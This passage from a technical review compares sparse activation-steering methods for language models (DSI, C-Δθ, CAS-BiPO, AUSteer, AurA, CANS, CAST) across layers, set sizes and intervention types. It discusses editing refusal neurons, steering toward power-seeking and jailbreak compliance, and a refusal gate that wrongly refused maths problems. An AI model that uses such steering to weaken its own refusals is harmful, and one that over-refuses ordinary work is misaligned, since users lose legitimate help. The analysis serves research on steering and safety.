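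The way attention outputs reach the residual stream may explain part of this gap. All the head outputs in a layer pass through the same matrix, so any set of fixed shifts in one layer adds up to a single fixed vector in the stream (except in Gemma 3, which normalises the result first). Single-layer DSI is therefore ordinary vector steering, with a vector built from n columns of that matrix. This vector can point in many more directions with 64 columns than with four. Shifting neurons in several layers can also have combined effects that one vector cannot, because a shift in an early layer changes how later layers respond.

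The choice of layer could also explain the gap. Distributed DSI could choose from all 28 to 36 layers, but the single-layer version had to use the one at one-third depth, whether or not that was a good place for the task. Function vectors, the dense method that Ernst and colleagues used for comparison, show how much this can matter:

| Function vectors | Abstractive: Llama | Abstractive: Qwen | Extractive: Llama | Extractive: Qwen |
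|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at one-third depth | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Best layer for each task | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Choosing a better layer was enough to raise average accuracy by 0.17 to 0.21 in three of the four columns. Single-layer DSI might improve in the same way, so the experiment shows that spreading a small set of neurons across layers works better than putting it in a fixed layer, but not whether it works better than putting it in the best layer. Spreading the set does avoid having to find the best layer first.

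### Refusal: the early layers and the last

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, found a very different profile in Llama 3.1 8B. They edited the model's weights instead of its activations, but chose where to edit with an attribution score. They added the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer to harmful requests, and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the resulting difference in next-token probabilities. They put the neurons from the 31 layers after the first in a single ranking and kept the top 20%.

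The neurons appear to be coordinates of the MLP's output, since there are 4,096 per layer. The paper's formulas match each one to a column of the MLP's second matrix, which would make them hidden units, but each layer has 14,336 of those. For each of five categories of harmful request, the ranking selected 25,395 of 126,976 neurons. The selected neurons were dense in layers 1 to 6 and in layer 31, the last, and sparse in between. The average Jaccard index between two categories was 0.571, which means that about 73% of the neurons selected for one category were also selected for the other.

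Kasliwal and colleagues infer that refusal depends on the early layers, which form representations, and the last layer, which determines the output. They suggest this is why their edits largely preserved scores on mathematics and general knowledge, which may depend more on the middle layers. The high scores in the early and last layers could also come from the comparison itself, because the two versions of each prompt end in different words. Early layers mostly represent words, so swapping their activations between the versions is close to swapping the words, which would change the next token whether or not refusal was involved. The last MLP writes almost directly to the output, so swapping its activations could also change the next token for reasons unrelated to refusal. Comparing two refusals with different wording would be a useful control, since high scores in the early layers would then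 reflect wording.

The number of neurons selected also affects how many layers look dense. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so a set of 25,395 must span at least seven layers, which is the number of dense layers that Kasliwal and colleagues report. Keeping the top 2% instead of the top 20% might have left only one or two dense layers.

Editing neurons with low attribution scores also worked to some extent, though editing high-scoring ones worked better, at least in Llama. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-ranked 20% of neurons with the same training settings, the refusal rate for harmful requests was on average 20 percentage points lower than with the highest-ranked 20%. But in Llama, editing the lowest-ranked neurons still raised the refusal rate for sexual requests from 8.4% to 46.2%, compared with 63.8% for the highest-ranked. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose from 8.0% to 70.6% with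 the lowest-ranked neurons and to 74.2% with the highest-ranked.

### Whether the best layer depends on the concept

LinEAS and DSI select similar layers for different concepts, which suggests that one choice of layers might work for every concept. However, two studies of dense steering suggest that different concepts may need different layers.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered by adding one vector at one layer. For each concept, they combined each of five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions and recorded the difference in the residual stream for each of the 500 combinations. At each layer, they measured how well these differences agreed in direction, using the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well. The layer with the highest agreement and the best layer for steering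 both varied by concept.

Agreement also shortened the search for a good layer. When an automated search was limited to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, it needed 39.8% fewer trials to come within 5% of the best result, averaged over three model families. The benefit of searching varies by concept. For some concepts, many combinations of layer and strength worked well, while for others performance fell sharply away from a narrow peak. If the peak is broad, noise in the judge's scores may mostly determine which layer appears best. Robertson and colleagues are most convincing on the concepts with narrow peaks, where testing at one fixed layer could make a usable vector look useless.

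In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. They put an instruction before each prompt to activate the concept, and steered only the layers where attention from later tokens to that instruction was significantly higher than chance would predict. They report that the location of concept features varied between concepts and between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method steered about 95% of the concepts, while earlier methods steered less than half.

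Most of that gain came from changing the token at which activations were read, which alone raised the success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%. The remaining 17 points or so came from the choice of layers combined with a new way of labelling the training examples. Which token worked better depended on the class. Steering worked for about three quarters of the fears when activations were read at one formatting token near the end of the prompt, but for only about a tenth when they were read two tokens later. For moods, the later token worked better (99% against 73%). A layer profile based on a single token position could therefore miss layers where the concept is easy to read at another position.

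These findings are compatible with the recurring layers in LinEAS and DSI. Davarmanesh et al. and Robertson et al. tested which layer works best for steering each concept, while DSI spread 256 neurons over a broad band of layers. The best single layer could vary by concept within that band. LinEAS covered only five similar concepts, too few to reveal much variation. For someone steering a new concept at a single layer, it seems sensible to start in the middle or later layers and try other layers before giving up on the concept.

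### Why the profiles disagree

It is harder to reconcile the profiles of the three methods that select individual neurons. They differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Method | Model | Kind of neuron | Basis of selection | Layers with most selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinEAS | Gemma2-2B | Coordinate of the normalised MLP output | Shifts or scale changes that survive the penalty | 14 to 16, or 5, 8 and 9 |
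| DSI on AxBench | Gemma-2 9B | Coordinate of an attention head's output | Effect on the probability of example replies | Late-middle and late |
| C-Δθ | Llama 3.1 8B | Coordinate of the MLP's output | Contribution to the difference between refusal and compliance | 1 to 6, and 31 |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of neuron studied. An MLP in an early layer can respond directly to the current word. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, which in the first few layers carry little information beyond their own identity. DSI covered only attention outputs, so its results do not show that early MLPs are unimportant.

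The scores also measure different effects. Kasliwal and colleagues estimate what happens when each neuron takes the value it had on the other version of the same prompt, so the change varies by prompt. DSI is designed to find a fixed shift that helps on all prompts. A neuron that represents individual words could score highly on the first measure but be useless for DSI, because no fixed shift would turn every refusal opening into the matching compliant one. Early layers are likely to contain many such neurons.

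The two methods also average scores differently, which widens the difference between them. In C-Δθ, Kasliwal and colleagues average the absolute values of a neuron's scores, while DSI's initial ranking keeps the signs. If a neuron's estimated effects on two prompts are +0.5 and −0.5, its average absolute score is 0.5, but its signed average is zero. The neuron matters on both prompts, but pushing it in a fixed direction would help on one and do equal harm on the other. The signed average is therefore the better guide for choosing neurons to shift by a fixed amount, and C-Δθ's selection of early layers is weak evidence that steering should begin there.

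Computing both scores for the same neurons of one model, with the same refusal prompts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores. If the early layers no longer had a high density of selected neurons once the signs were kept, the average would explain that density. If they still did, the next step would be to test whether the difference between MLP and attention neurons, or between Llama and Gemma, explains it.

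## Pruning weak neurons and the cost of a small set

The researcher has to decide how many of the selected neurons to keep. A smaller set is easier to inspect and leaves more of the model alone, but each neuron in it usually needs a larger shift to produce the same effect.

### Ways to shrink a set

The simplest way to choose the set is to rank the neurons by score and keep the top K. This fixes the size of the set, although one concept may need ten neurons and another a thousand. Using a score threshold instead, as in GAPS, lets the size vary. Neither rule accounts for overlap between neurons, because each neuron's score is the same regardless of which others are in the set.

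In stepwise removal, the researcher steers a large set of neurons, estimates how much of the effect would disappear without each one, and removes the neuron that matters least. Before the next removal, the researcher rescores the remaining neurons and resets their steering strengths, since strengths that suited the larger set may be too weak for the smaller one.

Measuring every removal exactly would be slow. Going from 2,560 neurons to 64 one at a time takes about 3.3 million trial interventions, each run on a whole set of prompts. Gradients give a faster estimate. Removing neuron i lowers the steering objective by about gᵢΔᵢ, where gᵢ is the objective's gradient with respect to that neuron in the steered model and Δᵢ is the neuron's current shift. Removing up to half of the set in each round then takes six rounds.

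DSI also lets dropped neurons return. Ernst and colleagues found that the initial ranking can be unreliable. They steered, one at a time, a random sample of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on English–French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, and some lowered the logit of the correct word. Their search also scores a set by the probability of the correct answer instead of its raw logit, since a neuron that raises every token's logit equally doesn't change the model's choice.

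### Redundant neurons

Suppose three neurons raise the logit of the desired token by these amounts:

| Neurons steered | Increase in the logit |
|---|---|
| A | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2.1 |
| A and C | 2.6 |
| B and C | 2.6 |
| A, B and C | 2.7 |

Neurons A and B do almost the same thing, so steering both has little more effect than steering one. If the researcher wants to keep two neurons, ranking neurons by their separate effects selects A and B, which have a combined effect of 2.1, whereas A and C would have a combined effect of 2.6.

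A different problem arises when neurons are ranked by how much removing each one from the full set reduces the effect. Removing A reduces it by 0.1, B by 0.1, and C by 0.6, so A and B both look dispensable. But removing both leaves only C, and the effect falls from 2.7 to 0.5. Stepwise removal avoids this because once A is gone, removing B would reduce the effect by a further 2.1, so B stays.

Adding neurons one at a time also works here. After A, adding B gains 0.1 and adding C gains 0.6, so C is the next choice. But this approach can miss neurons that work only in combination. If D and E each do nothing alone but add 3.0 together, neither looks worth adding first. Pruning from the full set keeps both, because removing either one loses 3.0. However, steering so many neurons at once may push the model far from its normal state, where the estimates are less reliable.

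*NeuroActiSep* (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect factual errors from MLP neurons, using either the top-ranked neurons or random draws from all layers. In all three models, the random draws had a higher average AUROC. Redundancy may explain this odd result. If the top-ranked neurons mostly repeat one another, a random set of the same size could contain more information. This was a test of detection, though, so the result may not carry over to steering.

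### The size of the shift

To first order, shifting neurons by Δᵢ changes the logit by Σ gᵢΔᵢ. Suppose all d neurons have the same gradient g, and dense steering shifts each one by δ. The total effect is dgδ. To get the same effect from K neurons, each needs a shift δ′ such that Kgδ′ = dgδ, so

δ′ = (d/K)·δ

The Euclidean length of the change is √d·δ for dense steering and √K·δ′ for sparse steering, so the sparse change is √(d/K) times as long. Steering with 64 neurons instead of 2,560 requires shifting each neuron 40 times as far and makes the total change 6.3 times as long.

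Unequal gradients reduce this price. For a given effect, the shortest possible change shifts each neuron in proportion to its gradient. Let q be the selected neurons' share of the sum of squared gradients:

q = (Σ gᵢ² over the selected neurons) / (Σ gᵢ² over all neurons)

The shortest sparse change is 1/√q times as long as the shortest dense one, and it shifts each selected neuron 1/q times as far. With equal gradients, q is 64/2,560, which again gives factors of 6.3 and 40. If the 64 selected neurons have gradients ten times as large as the rest, q is 0.72, so the sparse change is only 1.2 times as long and shifts each selected neuron 1.4 times as far.

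A sparse change can even be shorter than the dense one it replaces, because real steering vectors don't point in the direction of the gradient. Suppose four neurons have gradients of 2, 0.2, −0.4 and 0, and a dense vector shifts each by 0.5. Its effect is 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.9, and its length is 1.0. Shifting only the first neuron by 0.45 has the same effect at less than half the length.

If the gradients are nearly equal, though, the larger shifts can take neurons well outside their normal range. Suppose the 2,560 coordinates of the residual stream have a typical size of 1 and dense steering shifts each by 0.16. To match this, 64 coordinates would each need a shift of 6.4, a value that later layers may rarely have received in training. The sparse change would also increase the stream's overall size by about 42%, so after normalisation the other coordinates would be about 30% smaller,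 compared with about 1% smaller under dense steering. The first-order estimate is also unreliable for shifts this large, so they might not produce the intended effect.

### CAS-BiPO: masking a dense vector

*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) compares dense and sparse versions of the same method. The dense version, BiPO, learns a steering vector v from pairs of replies in which only one shows a given behaviour. Training adjusts v so that adding it favours the reply with the behaviour and subtracting it favours the other. The sparse version, CAS-BiPO, also learns a mask m with an entry between 0 and 1 for each residual-stream coordinate at one layer. Steering changes the state h to h + α(m ⊙ v), where α scales the change. After training, a threshold sets each mask entry to 0 or 1.

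They trained both versions for four behaviours on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, with three random seeds, and gave CAS-BiPO targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros in the mask. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour. For jailbreaks, the measure was the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered. These are the results at α = 2:

| Behaviour | Dense BiPO | CAS-BiPO, 70% target | CAS-BiPO, 80% target | CAS-BiPO, 90% target |
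|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 3.74 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Harmful requests answered (%) | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Doan and colleagues summarise this as 97–100% of dense effectiveness with 10–30% of the dimensions, but 10–30% was the target, and the masks kept more. They report 66–71% zeros for power-seeking and wealth-seeking and 55–57% for hallucination and jailbreaks, so CAS-BiPO changed about 29–34% of the coordinates for the first two behaviours and 43–45% for the other two.

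For power-seeking, the three targets produced masks of almost the same size, with 66%, 68% and 68% zeros, which probably explains why the three scores are so close. The targets may have had so little influence because, in the published formula, the sparsity penalty changes sign depending on whether the method adds or subtracts v. The method makes that choice at random in each training step, so the pressure to shrink the mask cancels out on average.

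The figure of 97–100% also overstates how much of dense steering's effect remains, because it is a ratio of raw scores on a scale that starts at 1. A fairer measure is the gain over the unsteered model. In the paper's significance tests for power-seeking, dense steering scored 1.79 at α = −1, 2.16 at α = 1 and 2.90 at α = 2, while CAS-BiPO scored 2.82 to 2.85 at α = 2. If the unsteered score lies between 1.79 and 2.16, CAS-BiPO kept about 89% to 95% of the gain.

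CAS-BiPO suppressed behaviours better than dense steering. At α = −2, it lowered the wealth-seeking score to between 1.12 and 1.14, compared with 1.40 for BiPO. But the same α may not produce changes of the same size in both methods, and Doan and colleagues report neither perplexity nor general-knowledge scores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the smaller set did less damage, which is the main reason to use one.

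They also argue that the mask selects the coordinates that matter. When they steered layer 15 with a mask covering 26.7% of the coordinates, those coordinates accounted for 94.3% of the change at layer 16. But the residual stream carries any shift forward to the next layer, so whichever coordinates they steered would probably change most. Steering with a random mask of the same size would be a better control.

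### AUSteer: at most 100 activations

Feng and colleagues needed far fewer neurons. Their method, AUSteer, chooses up to 100 across all layers, from the outputs of either attention heads or MLPs. Like SADI, it compares each neuron's activations when the same question is paired with a correct answer and with an incorrect one. A neuron's score is the share of pairs in which its activation is higher with the correct answer or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger.

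Matching the questions removes variation unrelated to correctness. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 on three correct answers, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 on the matching incorrect ones. Its activation is higher on the correct answer in every pair, so its score is 1. Its AUROC, which also compares answers to different questions, is 0.67. Like AUROC, the score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

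AUSteer changes few activations. It multiplies each one by 1 + αr if it is usually higher on correct answers and by 1 − αr if it is usually lower, where r is the neuron's score. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 50 and r = 0.9, the factor is 46 for neurons that are usually higher and −44 for those that are usually lower. The negative factor reverses the activation's sign, although Feng and colleagues write that scaling preserves it.

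The table compares AUSteer with three methods that steer whole vectors. CAA adds a difference-in-means vector to the residual stream, while ITI and SADI steer between 2 and 64 whole attention heads. Scores are average accuracy (%) on three commonsense and two mathematics tests.

| Method | Activations changed | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Gemma2-9B-it | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
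| CAA | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| ITI | 256 to 16,384 | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| SADI | 256 to 16,384 | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer, attention heads | at most 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, MLPs | at most 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

Both versions of AUSteer beat all three baselines on every model, though sometimes by very little. AUSteer also reduced toxicity more than these baselines on LLaMA2 and Qwen3, while on Gemma2 nearly every method scored about 99%.

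Much of the advantage seems to come from how AUSteer changes the neurons. On Gemma2, when Feng and colleagues replaced the scaling with a fixed shift equal to the difference in means, accuracy fell from 83.96% to 82.05%, which reduced the lead over CAA from 2.85 points to 0.94. The choice of neurons also matters, since random neurons gave only 79.08%. Choosing them by the difference in means, as SADI does, gave 83.12%, so AUSteer's new score for choosing neurons improves accuracy by less than a point over an existing one.

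Feng and colleagues also tested larger sets on COPA, a commonsense test, with LLaMA2. Accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 neurons, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering. With 10,000 it was 70.4%. They conclude that steering more neurons makes the model worse, but the difference between 70.8% and 70.4% is only two questions out of 500. CAA changed 4,096 coordinates and scored 75.2% on the same test, so steering a large set can help if the changes are suitable. AUSteer's scaling may be too strong for thousands of neurons at once.

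Steering can also adjust the pruned neurons. Feng and colleagues damped the lowest-ranked neurons instead of amplifying the highest-ranked ones. On BoolQ, this raised LLaMA2's accuracy from 70.52% to 73.36%, compared with 75.57% for AUSteer. On COPA, accuracy rose by less than a point.

A small set saves almost no computing time. On Gemma2, each test question took 0.46 seconds with AUSteer, 0.47 with SADI and 0.45 without steering.

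### Choosing K on held-out data

Choosing K, the number of neurons to steer, properly takes three sets of examples: one to score the neurons, one to compare values of K, and one to test the final choice. Each value of K needs its own tuned steering strength. If several values perform about equally well on the second set, the smallest is a sensible choice.

Choosing K on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose 100 combinations of K and strength all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so if the combinations' errors were independent, the best one would score about 84.5% by luck. In practice the combinations tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the inflation. Still, AUSteer's lead over SADI on COPA with LLaMA2 is only 4 points.

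Feng and colleagues don't say whether their main search used held-out data, but they also ran a separate search on 100 validation examples. That search gave an average accuracy of 61.03% on LLaMA2, compared with 61.34% for the main search and 59.49% for SADI, so any inflation from tuning on test data seems small. With 100 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 4 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish neighbouring values of K. This did little harm because many values work. On COPA, accuracy varied by only about 1.5% across K from 64 to 100 and α from 20 to 50.

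The best K varied from 2 to 100 across tasks and models in these experiments, so a K that works for one concept is only a starting point for the next.

### Whether repeated selection finds the same neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested an earlier claim that a few MLP neurons track whether a model is making up its answer. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these two groups, using all 348,160 MLP neurons as inputs and an L1 penalty that left 4 to 10 of them in use. They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the original dataset with replacement.

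| Question set | Neurons selected | Average Jaccard index between repeats | Selected neurons that correlate strongly with an unselected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 0.47 | 7 of 10 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 0.69 | 8 of 8 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 |

Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons. This is far more than expected by chance with 348,160 candidates, but roughly a third of the set still changes from one sample to the next. The last column suggests why. When two neurons are strongly correlated (here, a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value), an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. An L2 penalty spreads the weight over both. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons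 ranked near the top.

Different sets of neurons can carry much the same information. The neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. But the selected neurons had little effect on the model's answers. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, so it doesn't establish that they matter more than random ones.

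Steering can work just as well when different runs select different neurons. In the redundancy example, one run might select A and C and another B and C. The Jaccard index between these sets is only 0.33, but both raise the logit by 2.6. AUSteer's results were similarly stable when Feng and colleagues changed how they chose the incorrect answers, with an average accuracy on LLaMA2 of 61.53% instead of 61.34%.

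Keeping only the neurons that appear in most runs can therefore make the set worse. If A and B each appear in half the runs and C appears in all of them, an 80% cutoff keeps only C, which gives 0.5. Grouping strongly correlated neurons before counting how often each group appears would avoid this.

### How many neurons each method used

The table lists sizes that worked, which may not be the smallest possible. The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a candidate. CAS-BiPO's smallest mask covers 27% of one layer's residual-stream coordinates, but only 0.8% of those in all 32 layers. The tasks also differ, and DSI needed more neurons for full replies than for the one-word answers listed here. For C-Δθ, which edits weights, Kasliwal and colleagues fixed the share at 20% in advance. The table omits GAPS because the size of its set is unknown.

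| Method | Unit counted | Model | Candidates | Neurons changed | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert neurons ("bird") | Output coordinate of a weight matrix, all layers | GPT2-L | 414,720 | 60 to 200 | 0.01% to 0.05% |
| Differentiable masking (verb number) | LSTM hidden unit | LSTM | 1,300 | 3 to 5 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| DSI (one-word answers) | Attention-head output coordinate, all layers | Qwen 3 8B | 147,456 | 64 | 0.04% |
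| AUSteer | Attention-head or MLP output coordinate, all layers | LLaMA2-7B | 131,072 | at most 100 | at most 0.08% |
| SADI, attention heads | Attention-head output coordinate, in whole heads | LLaMA2-7B | 131,072 | 256 to 8,192 | 0.2% to 6.3% |
| LinEAS | Coordinate of a normalised layer output | Qwen-7B | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| C-Δθ | MLP output coordinate, 31 layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 126,976 | 25,395 | 20% |
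| CAS-BiPO | Residual-stream coordinate, one layer | Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 1,092 to about 1,840 | 27% to 45% |

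## Fixing, damping, shifting or gating the selected neurons

The number of neurons an intervention changes does not reliably predict how much it damages the model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons of Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) rescaled every MLP neuron of Qwen3-4B and reported no loss in its average score on tests of general ability. The three neurons are a worst case, because the search that found them targeted neurons the whole model depends on. Still, how many neurons can be changed safely depends on what the intervention does to each one.

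### Fixing, zeroing, damping and shifting

Let z be a neuron's activation at the current token. The table gives the formula for each common action and the result for a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 for toxicity, both when it is strongly active (z = 2.0) and when it is almost inactive (z = 0.1).

| Action | New activation | If z = 2.0 | If z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at the mean on concept texts (μ = 1.5) | μ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
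| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp by a constant (β = 0.5) | βz | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Damp with AurA | [1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)]·z | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Add a shift (αv = −0.6) | z + αv | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff made GPT-2 write about birds by fixing neurons at their mean activations on concept texts. They calculated each neuron's mean, μ, by averaging its highest activation in each sentence, so the intervention holds the neuron at its typical peak at every token. That may be why the model mostly repeated the word "bird" once they had fixed 200 neurons.

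Fixing or zeroing a neuron's activation gives it the same value whatever text the model is reading. Damping lets the activation vary with the text, but over a smaller range, and hardly changes it when it is already near zero. Shifting preserves the full range of variation but changes an inactive neuron's activation by as much as an active one's.

To remove a neuron's influence, researchers sometimes fix it at a mean instead of at zero, on the theory that an average value is more normal for the model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that in reward models, which score replies during training, fixing neurons at a mean gave more variable results than zeroing them.

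Damping, like SADI's multiplication, has a problem with negative activations. AurA acts on MLP values before the nonlinear function, where they can be negative, so damping can move a neuron's value away from its average on harmless texts.

None of these actions has to slow the model down. Suau and colleagues damp a neuron by multiplying its row of the weight matrix and its bias by the damping factor once, before the model runs. A constant shift can also be added to the bias beforehand. But the resulting model applies the same change at every token, whether or not the text is toxic.

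### Damping more neurons than zeroing allows

Suau and colleagues introduced AurA in 2024 and compared these actions on MPT-7B, a 2023 model. They ranked the 655,360 candidate neurons in its MLPs by AUROC for toxicity. Their toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so it is much higher than the percentage of toxic continuations that Fereidouni and colleagues report.

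Zeroing a small number of the top neurons reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000, or 0.3% of the candidates, raised both toxicity and perplexity. Halving the activations gave a better trade-off between the two and kept working up to about 4,000 neurons. Halving the activations of random sets of neurons did not work and mainly raised perplexity.

| Action on MPT-7B | Neurons changed | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity (5.98 unsteered) |
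|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Best number found | 1.1 times | +0.06 |
| Damp by the best constant | Best number found | 2.3 times | +0.92 |
| Damp by the best constant | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | above 1,000 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times | +0.34 |

AurA and the constant damping in the third row change exactly the same neurons, but AurA raises perplexity by only a third of a point, while constant damping makes the model unusable. Most of these neurons have an AUROC only just above 0.5, so AurA barely changes them. Even the best detectors in the models tested keep roughly 20% to 30% of their activation under AurA. Because AurA changes a few neurons a lot and very many only slightly, the number of neurons it changes is a misleading measure of its strength. *SGM* (2025) applies the same damping formula to models that handle images as well as text, but adds a cutoff so that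 neurons with a low AUROC keep their full activation.

AurA did not beat zeroing on every model. The table shows five of the seven models that Suau and colleagues tested, with toxicity first and perplexity second. For zeroing, they report the number of neurons that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by 2 or more.

| Model | No intervention | Zeroing, tuned | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
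| GPT2-XL | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.348 / 28.90 | 0.289 / 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.346 / 8.99 | 0.180 / 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 | 0.290 / 6.04 | 0.187 / 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.131 / 7.92 | 0.218 / 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.103 / 6.78 | 0.173 / 6.96 |

On Mistral-7B, AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2, but zeroing cut it by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity less. AurA's main advantage there is that it needs no tuning, whereas zeroing requires finding the right number of neurons for each model. Suau and colleagues note that Mistral and Llama 2 differ from the other models in having gated MLPs, but they leave open why this would favour zeroing. Current models generally have gated MLPs too, so the results on Mistral and Llama 2 are probably the better guide to how the two methods would perform on them.

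Interventions can harm a model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 answered 49.0% of questions correctly without intervention, 46.4% with AurA and only 31.8% with zeroing, although the two interventions had almost the same perplexity. On Falcon-7B, AurA did more harm than zeroing, lowering the score from 38.2% to 22.7% while perplexity rose by only 0.52. Part of that drop occurred because AurA made the answers wordier, and the test marks "The Orioles come from Baltimore" as wrong when the expected answer is "Baltimore". Accepting such answers reduces the drop from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still large.

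Across the seven models, human raters judged AurA's continuation less coherent than the original in an average of 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the figures were 50% and 7%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text may not reflect this loss of coherence because it does not measure the model's own writing.

### Scaling every neuron within a budget

AurA's damping factor depends only on how well a neuron detects toxicity, so two neurons with the same AUROC get the same factor even if one is also essential for grammar. Wu and colleagues account for a neuron's other roles in CANS, which multiplies each MLP neuron by its own factor, 1 + Δ. For each neuron j, they estimate a benefit, gⱼ, and a harm, Fⱼ.

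The benefit is an attribution score: the neuron's activation times its gradient, where the gradient is that of the log-probability of words the researcher wants to make more or less likely. To estimate the cost, the model writes continuations of ordinary prompts, and Fⱼ is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of those continuations changes as neuron j is scaled. A small constant added to each Fⱼ keeps it above zero. CANS then solves

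maximise Σ gⱼΔⱼ, subject to ½ Σ FⱼΔⱼ² ≤ ε

where the budget ε limits how far the model's predictions on ordinary text may drift. The solution is

Δⱼ = c · gⱼ/Fⱼ

with c chosen to use up the whole budget. If two neurons have the same benefit but one costs four times as much to change, CANS changes it a quarter as far. A final step caps each Δⱼ so that no neuron changes too much. The factors go into the weights, as AurA's do.

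On RealToxicityPrompts, CANS cut Qwen3-4B's rate of toxic output from 19.17% to 1.00%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate from 15.50% to 1.75%, and the model's average general-ability score fell by 1.11 points. The toxic examples that CANS learned from are also completions of RealToxicityPrompts, so CANS may reduce toxicity less on other kinds of text. Its estimate of the damage from changing neurons treats them as independent, so it can miss damage from changing several together.

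CANS weakens the case for small sets, which rests largely on the harm done by moving neurons that have little to do with the concept. A method that estimates the harm from moving each neuron can move the more harmful ones only slightly, without having to exclude any.

### Deciding when to steer

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only at tokens where the text calls for it. This takes a gate, g, that multiplies the steering vector:

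h ← h + α · g(h) · v

With g = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary steering.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a method with a gate that is either 0 or 1. CAST needs a condition vector c as well as a steering vector. To make a model refuse only harmful requests, they record hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts and use the direction along which these vary most as c. At run time, CAST projects the hidden state onto c and computes the cosine similarity between the state and its projection. The gate opens when this similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ. They search over layers, thresholds and sides of the threshold for the combination that best separates the two sets of prompts. Once the gate opens, CAST adds the steering vector at every later token.

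On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts not used to build the vectors, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Adding the same refusal vector without a gate made models refuse harmless prompts as well.

A gate can fail badly on text unlike its training examples. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST as a rival method, every model scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. This may be partly because the gate opened when the similarity was below the threshold, as in the Hermes 2 Pro experiment. A low similarity means only that the hidden state is nearly at right angles to the condition vector, which could be true of many kinds of text. Lee and colleagues' harmless prompts were everyday instructions,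 and a threshold fitted to those might not classify mathematics problems as harmless.

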